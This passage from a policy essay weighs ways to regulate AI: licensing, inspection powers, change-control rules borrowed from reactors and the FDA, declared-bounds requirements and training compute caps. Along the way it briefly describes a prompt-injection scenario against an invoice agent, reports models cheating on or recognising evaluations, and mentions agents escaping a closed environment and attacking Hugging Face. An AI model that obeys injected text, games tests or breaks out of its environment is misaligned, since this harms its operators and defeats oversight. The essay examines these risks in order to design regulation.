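The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) would instead match the required evidence to a system's risk tier. A system strong in one of autonomy, generality and intelligence would need a safety audit before deployment. A system strong in two would need an approved assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level. A system strong in all three would need a formal proof that people can control it. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large language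 model, so this requirement amounts to a ban for now.

### Who could do the checking

In Britain, ControlAI proposes making AISI the regulator. AISI now tests models but has no power to license them. Speakers at an event in Parliament in September 2026 also called for licensing and for a legal basis for AISI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). An American regulator would need new powers from Congress, and *Governing AI R&D* (2025) identifies the procedural constraints on agency rulemaking as the largest legal obstacle to an approval regime.

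A regulator would also need methods that do not exist. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of the proposal, Khan (2026) found no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, no definition of "severe risk", and hardly any qualified outside auditors. Definitions can take years to settle. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government had not decided which incidents count.

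The same gaps would affect ControlAI's licences, since its brief leaves the thresholds to a future board. They matter less for the invoice agent, because an inspector can already test a €10,000 cap or a list of three servers. Khan also suggests that, because there are only about five leading frontier developers, government staff could assess them directly without waiting for a private auditing industry to develop.

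Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A busy regulator would therefore let more models through. Khan proposes that a missed deadline lead to a limited extension by default instead. Reactor rules also default to caution when a deadline passes. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

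### Inspection and revocation

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, contains detailed inspection powers that a licensing regulator could also use. Unlike the briefs, it does not require licences or ban unbounded AI.

An inspector could enter a company's premises, copy its records and require access to any AI system to test it. The inspector could also forbid the company to watch or record the tests, which would make it hard for it to train its models to pass them. These powers would make inspectors more independent than METR was when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but they would not stop a model from recognising a test.

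A suspension notice could stop a company's work if the Home Secretary reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law and that its work could contribute to superintelligence. An emergency direction could stop the work for up to six months even if the company had broken no rule. Renewing the direction would require a review and a statement to Parliament. People convicted of developing superintelligence could go to prison for life, and the court would normally order the model's weights to be destroyed.

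In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an agency that would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to override a shutdown command.

However, inspectors need to know where to look. In remarks published by the Institute for Law & AI, Mackenzie Arnold of the institute called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more visibility into the systems that companies use internally.

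A regulator that revokes a licence also needs a way to shut the system down. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an emergency. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that perform a licensed amount of computation and then need fresh permission to continue. A regulator could stop a model running on such chips by withholding that permission, without sending anyone to the site.

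### Changes that invalidate the evidence

A licence for an AI system is harder to keep up to date than one for a reactor, because a company can change the system in an afternoon.

| Change | Evidence it may invalidate |
|---|---|
| New scaffold | Tests that found the model unable to do something |
| Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) | Evidence that the model refuses requests or has unlearned a subject |
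| New tool | The list of what the system can reach, and any argument that depends on it |
| Longer memory | Tests that treated runs as independent, since text from one invoice could now affect the next |
| Model update by the supplier | All tests of the model's behaviour |

Limits that software enforces survive most of these changes, but a new tool can bypass such a limit without touching it.

Suppose the manufacturer gives its agent a tool for updating suppliers' phone numbers and email addresses. The tool doesn't make the model more capable, so the change might get automatic approval under ControlAI's rule. But the clerks confirm new bank accounts by calling the number on file. A fraudster who tricked the agent into changing that number could answer the call and confirm a false account. The agent also accepts invoices only from email addresses on file, so the fraudster could trick it into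 adding an address to its permitted inputs.

A test based on capability can also be burdensome to apply. Small changes to a scaffold can raise scores sharply, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, so a developer often can't tell whether an upgrade is significant until it has rerun the evaluations.

### The reactor rule

American reactor operators may change a plant without asking the regulator first if the change passes a set of tests. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a company needs prior approval for any change that would alter the technical specifications in its licence. It also needs approval if the change would do any of the following:

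- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment failure that the safety analysis covers;
- make possible a new type of accident, or an equipment failure with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation that the safety analysis used.

Otherwise the company keeps a written record of its reasons and reports the change to the NRC within two years. An earlier version of the rule required approval for any "unreviewed safety question". NRC (1999) describes a staff proposal to drop that term and permit minimal increases in risk.

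For the invoice agent, the declaration would correspond to the technical specifications, and the safety case to the safety analysis. The declaration lists five tools, so adding a sixth would always need the regulator's approval, even if it only looked up expected delivery dates in the company's own records. A regulator could avoid this by keeping only the critical limits in the declaration and moving the list of tools to the safety case. The company could then add the delivery tool without the regulator's approval. The contact tool would still need that approval, because it makes a new type of accident possible.

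The last item on the list would be especially useful for AI. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, and under this rule a company would need permission to switch to a scoring method that gave more favorable results.

The other tests would be harder to apply. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often accidents happen, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often an agent will mislead a clerk. The company would also judge its own changes, and two years is a long time to wait for a report when suppliers may update their models several times a year.

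### The FDA's change plans

The FDA approves certain changes to medical devices in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer submits a plan along with its device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

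The changes must stay within the device's intended use. Departures from the plan, and most changes to the plan itself, still need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The FDA also wants the plan to cover a limited number of specific changes (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has already authorised such plans for several classes of device.

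The manufacturer of the invoice agent could submit a plan covering the delivery tool and updates to the rented model. For each update, it might promise to run 3,000 simulated invoices and keep the old model if any of them produced a misleading note. It could keep the old model only while the supplier still offered it. The contact tool would need a new submission unless the plan already listed it, in which case a regulator reviewing the plan could notice the problem with the phone numbers.

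The FDA's method suits changes a company can foresee, and the reactor rule can handle unexpected ones. An AI regulator could use both, with planned changes tested under an agreed protocol and any other change judged by its effect on the safety case. It would also need reports more often than every two years.

Review could still be a large burden. Pesce points out in *Turing Police* that a good scaffold might make a modest, unregulated model nearly as capable as a regulated one, so almost every business application could end up needing a review. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites this kind of problem as a reason to regulate large AI developers as companies, as American law regulates insurers, instead of regulating each model or use. Rules for companies would last longer than rules for particular models, but complying with them would not by itself show that any one system stays within its limits.

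### How close current law comes

None of the main laws in Europe and the United States requires a developer to declare limits on what a general-purpose model can do and show that the model cannot exceed them.

| Rule | Declared bounds | Safety argument | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | No, only a description of intended tasks and permitted uses | Partly, for the most capable models | Yes, mostly to regulators and customers |
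| California's SB 53 | No, but companies set their own risk thresholds | No | Yes, to the public |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No, but outside auditors check compliance | Yes |
| White House accord | No | No | Voluntary, with an outside auditor |

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety argument. Its code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes this passage. The code also asks signatories to explain to the regulator why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, which a company can do without listing the tasks the model is limited to.

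California requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. A company that ignores its own framework breaks the law, so the framework works a little like a declaration. But the company chooses the framework's thresholds, which trigger precautions instead of limiting what the model can do.

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to a Mondaq article of April 2026, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), adds outside audits. Khan objects that under OpenAI's framework the company hires and pays its auditor, who checks whether it followed its own rules but not whether those rules were strict enough. The same objections would apply to any similar scheme.

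The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. The Associated Press reported that month that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the agreement. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress introduced in September, is closer to a bounds requirement because it concerns how organisations deploy agents, but Common Dreams reports that the bill's guidelines would be voluntary.

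### Published weights

All these rules assume that a company controls the system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can fine the developer or revoke its licence, but cannot recall the copies. People who build on those copies have little reason to seek an application licence. Khan notes that the developer cannot observe incidents, so reporting duties in effect exempt open models.

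ControlAI's compute licence would not cover most of these users, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A server with eight H100 chips can run many large published models, and its computing power is less than a tenth of the licensing threshold.

A regulator could require developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. A paper from LawAI describes an American system with licences for hardware, for creating frontier models, and for disseminating them. Publication could not be reversed, and limits imposed from outside the model would no longer apply once others had the weights. The developer would therefore have to rely mainly on evidence that it had limited what the model itself can do.

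*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, objects that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, any more than they could for a computer or a pen, and that a rule demanding such a guarantee would stop people from using models directly and leave full access to a few organisations. The objection is strong against a rule covering every misuse but weaker against one covering a single ability, such as help with biological weapons, because researchers can test whether an ability returns after retraining.

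Metered chips would offer some control over published models, since the models need chips to run. But the meter would have to be built into each chip, and chips people already own would keep running without it.

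## Would the requirement ban general-purpose AI?

A rule that requires developers to declare a system's limits could make general-purpose AI illegal without ever mentioning it. The argument that it would do so has three premises:

1. The rule forbids a system unless its developer shows that the system stays within a declared list of tasks and inputs.
2. Nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose model, because users supply its tasks.
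3. If the developer declares a shorter list instead, no evidence available today could show that the model stays within it.

If all three are true, the rule forbids the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, however safe they are.

### Does the rule demand a list?

ControlAI's wording gives the first premise little support. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House, would forbid systems unless "a robust safety case can be made regarding their capabilities of concern". The plan would also forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and create a licence for training very large models. Both measures would be largely unnecessary if every general-purpose model were already illegal.

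Under the submission, only companies that build applications on a licensed model would have to declare the purposes and sectors the model would serve. This is meant to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval for one narrow use. The applicant would not have to show that the model cannot serve other purposes.

The reply is that the safety case must also ensure that AIs remain "predictable and controllable". A regulator could reasonably decide that nobody can predict what a model will do when its tasks are set in the prompt. The first premise is therefore true of a strict declaration rule, but whether it is true of ControlAI's plan depends on the board that sets the thresholds.

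### Does a list have to cover the model?

The second premise is about models, but people use systems built on them. The furniture manufacturer can list what its invoice agent does, even though the underlying model could also write poetry.

Applying the requirement to finished systems would allow many products, but not ChatGPT, which is finished and still general-purpose. It would also leave out training and testing, when the developer runs the model before any product exists. The developer could declare the training environment as a separate system and list the servers and files the model may access, but that declaration would no longer apply once the company released the model to customers.

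### Is the missing evidence impossible or only missing?

Developers have more evidence than the third premise suggests, such as filtered training data and spending limits enforced by software. But this evidence supports claims that a system cannot do particular things, while the premise concerns a complete list of what it can do.

Some writers on AI safety warn that a law requiring provable safety would become a permanent ban if proof turned out to be impossible, even if lawmakers had been confident that someone would find a way. How much this matters depends on what the law requires developers to prove. A requirement that a general-purpose model perform only listed tasks is close to a contradiction, since a model that met it would no longer be general, and more research would not change that.

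Nobody can yet give good evidence that a frontier model lacks a particular ability or cannot break out of a data centre, but no known theorem rules out doing so. A rule requiring such evidence would ban general-purpose models until the science improved, and perhaps for only some of the listed abilities.

### Three versions of the rule

The table applies three versions of the rule to four systems. The chatbot answers questions from the public and has no tools. The coding agent writes and runs programs for a software company, and the invoice agent uses a rented frontier model. In the third version, developers may declare exclusions instead of tasks, and the regulator allows one breach per million runs, including runs in which someone attacks the system.

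| Version of the rule | Consumer chatbot | Coding agent | Invoice agent | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the model itself | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful, unless a small model trained only on invoices replaces the rented one | Lawful |
| Limits on each deployed system | Lawful if the rule covers only direct effects, otherwise unlawful | Lawful if it covers only direct effects and the agent can reach only listed files and servers | Lawful, probably without its free-text notes | Lawful |
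| One tolerated breach per million runs | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Lawful for payments; its notes would need about three million clean test runs | Lawful |

The first version is a de facto ban, as predicted. It would outlaw even the invoice agent, whose payments are about as well controlled as those of any AI product. A supporter could defend this by arguing that anyone who stole the agent's weights could run them without any of the manufacturer's limits.

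The second version would allow most business software. But the chatbot passes only because the rule ignores what people do with its answers, so the law would not cover help with weapons. The coding agent's result also assumes that its closed environment stays closed, and OpenAI's closed environment did not stay closed in July 2026.

The verdicts in the third version depend on the tolerated breach rate and on whether attacks count. In OpenAI's tests, 0.21% of automated prompt injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, 2,100 times the tolerated rate, so a coding agent that reads outside documents would fail by a wide margin. If the regulator tolerated one breach in 100, the same agent might pass, but a patient attacker would still get through eventually. If the regulator counted only ordinary use, the chatbot and the coding agent would both have a better chance, but the law would barely cover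 attacks.

AlphaFold passes all three versions of the requirement because its output has a fixed form. A program that designs nerve agents would pass for the same reason, so legislators would need a separate rule for dangerous tasks.

### What campaigners, companies and governments want

ControlAI expects its rules to allow plenty of AI. Its submission argues that the United States could safely build many "tool" or "narrow" systems, for uses from cancer research to national security. It contrasts these with artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can. A general-purpose chatbot that falls short of that standard belongs to neither group, and the submission leaves the regulator to decide whether to allow it.

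One early critic of *A Narrow Path* found its ban on unbounded AI reasonable, despite calling the paper's conditions costly and expecting the necessary laws to be unpopular. The critic objected mainly to the ban on AIs improving other AIs, because programmers already relied on AI assistants and nobody could say when their help became a "major" contribution. A company would also fight harder against a rule that interfered with its everyday research than against one about documentation.

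Some supporters of strict rules accept that the most powerful systems would be illegal or commercially unviable, and think this is right as long as nobody can show that those systems are safe. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes starting with liability because it can be imposed on companies sooner than licensing. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for harm without proof of fault, and their executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this by making a safety case that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

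Under Aguirre's first step, an unproven general-purpose model would be legal, but its developer would face heavy liability if it caused harm. He hopes companies would then decline to build full AGI until they could control it, and he would let judges halt work that clearly endangered the public. However, no company could pay for a catastrophe. Aguirre calls liability the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risk and wants licensing to follow.

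Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks a company whose work carries a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those in nuclear power or commercial aviation. He would make it illegal for the company to proceed until a neutral third party certified that it met clear standards. He also warns that restraint can concentrate power and give authoritarian governments an advantage.

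Anthropic's official position is milder, though it became stricter during 2026. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes an outline for legislation that he published on 30 November. Under the outline, companies would have to assess risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

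If nobody could show whether a model was safe or dangerous, Anthropic's draft bill would let the company release it, while ControlAI's plan would not let the company even develop it. Under the bill, which Anthropic has shown to lawmakers, the government could block a release that threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an outside evaluator would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge.

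Other companies once accepted something close to ControlAI's default. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders quotes OpenAI as having said it would "halt further development" and Meta as having said it would "stop development" if their models outgrew their safeguards. Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, Semafor reported. Under those pledges, the companies would have judged their own safeguards.

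The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would go further than a bounds requirement in one respect. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Until a new federal department had staff and rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. Existing chatbots could apparently stay on sale, but their makers could not update them.

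After that, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The permanent ban on superintelligence might also catch general-purpose AI. The sponsors' summary covers any system that can easily be modified to "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a strict regulator could decide that today's best models already qualify. According to The Standard, the House text covers AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity. This wording would leave more room for general-purpose AI, because the first test requires AI to surpass people, not just match them.

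Neither bill had passed committee when these reports appeared. The Standard notes that the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight. A bounds requirement is therefore unlikely to become federal law soon.

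### What happened with drugs and reactors

Until 1962, an American drug company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of that year also required "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that the drug worked as claimed.

The economist Sam Peltzman studied the law's effects in 1973. Companies had introduced about 40 drugs a year with new active ingredients in the decade or so before the law, and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman used the earlier period to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He predicted no such fall, so he attributed the entire fall to the law.

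In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas made a better comparison, with Britain, which had tightened its safety checks but did not yet require proof that drugs worked. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because researchers had already made the easier discoveries. The remaining gap suggests regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

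Some of the missing drugs would have been useless. The FDA also reviewed the drugs it had approved on evidence of safety alone between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Many of them stayed on sale during the review, which took most of two decades. A legislature could give existing AI models a similar grace period.

The comparison with AI is limited, because drug companies could meet the new standard. Controlled trials already existed, and each company had to prove a narrow, positive claim, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure. It did not have to prove that the drug does nothing else, and doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for purposes the FDA never reviewed. A bounds requirement, by contrast, would make AI developers prove that their systems can do nothing beyond the declared limits. Generative medical devices are a closer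 parallel. The FDA had authorised none by September 2026, although few companies have sought authorisation.

The NRC issued no permit to build a new power reactor between 1978 and 2012, but this does not show that licensing amounted to a ban, because utilities had stopped asking for permits. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974, as electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and high interest rates made long projects expensive.

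Regulation probably made reactors more expensive, but studies disagree about how much. Eash-Gates and colleagues (*Joule*, 2020) traced more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Some of the extra supervision existed to satisfy the regulator, so the study does not rule out licensing as a cause. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found in 2016 that costs had fallen over time in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors.

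Reactor companies, like drug companies, knew how to produce the evidence, because engineers could calculate how a plant would behave in an accident. Both regimes raised costs and slowed an industry down. They are a fair guide to the effect of a rule that AI developers can meet with effort, such as limits on each deployed system. They understate the effect of a rule that no developer can meet, because developers could not get a licence however much they spent.

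### A cap on computing power instead

A legislator who wants to stop dangerous AI could limit the computation used in training instead of requiring developers to demonstrate limits on what their systems can do. The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It was first published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The plan proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that could last for decades.

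The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train a new model of that size. Existing models could stay in use.

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge a safety case. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. Governments would track new chips, locate old ones, and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

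The 16-chip limit leaves some room to cheat. Sixteen chips, each running at its full 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about two years to reach the prohibited level but only a week to pass the level at which a run needs approval. Inspectors would not see such a run, so Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find it.

Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, the requirement would fall about 100-fold in a little over four years, so a run of 10²² operations could produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ does today. A single advance can also cause a large drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by an estimated factor of 7.2.

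The treaty would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms. These restrictions would be much harder to verify than limits on chips, because governments would have to monitor thousands or tens of thousands of researchers through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that the treaty would sacrifice beneficial uses of AI and the American lead and create powers that a government could abuse. However, they think that building superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

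Another weakness of a cap on training is that it does not depend on what a system does. The consumer chatbot, the coding agent and the invoice agent would all remain lawful if they ran on existing models. So would the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, since developers could keep giving trained models new tools and better scaffolds. A bounds requirement would apply to decisions to add those tools and scaffolds. The cap would also forbid a large new model even if its developer could show that it was harmless.

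The treaty also raises the question of bounds because it makes exceptions for safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars, and someone would have to decide whether a system that answers medical questions qualifies. Its restrictions would end only when conditions such as a long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus on the methods had been met. This would require a demonstration from the whole field instead of from one developer.

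The treaty depends on rival governments holding back together. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Carlsmith argues that the incentives to hold back may be stronger than people assume. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A government that expects its rival to race has reason to race too, but if it expects the rival to hold back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning might not be worth that. These incentives lead both governments to hold back only if both believe the risk is real.

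Aguirre would combine the two approaches. His essay proposes capping a model's total computation at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit, and also capping how fast a system may run. He describes computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, and expects a cap to prevent dangerous AGI only if it is quite low. Under his cap, companies could still train general-purpose models far larger than DeepSeek-R1, and regulators would use safety cases to decide which of them to allow.
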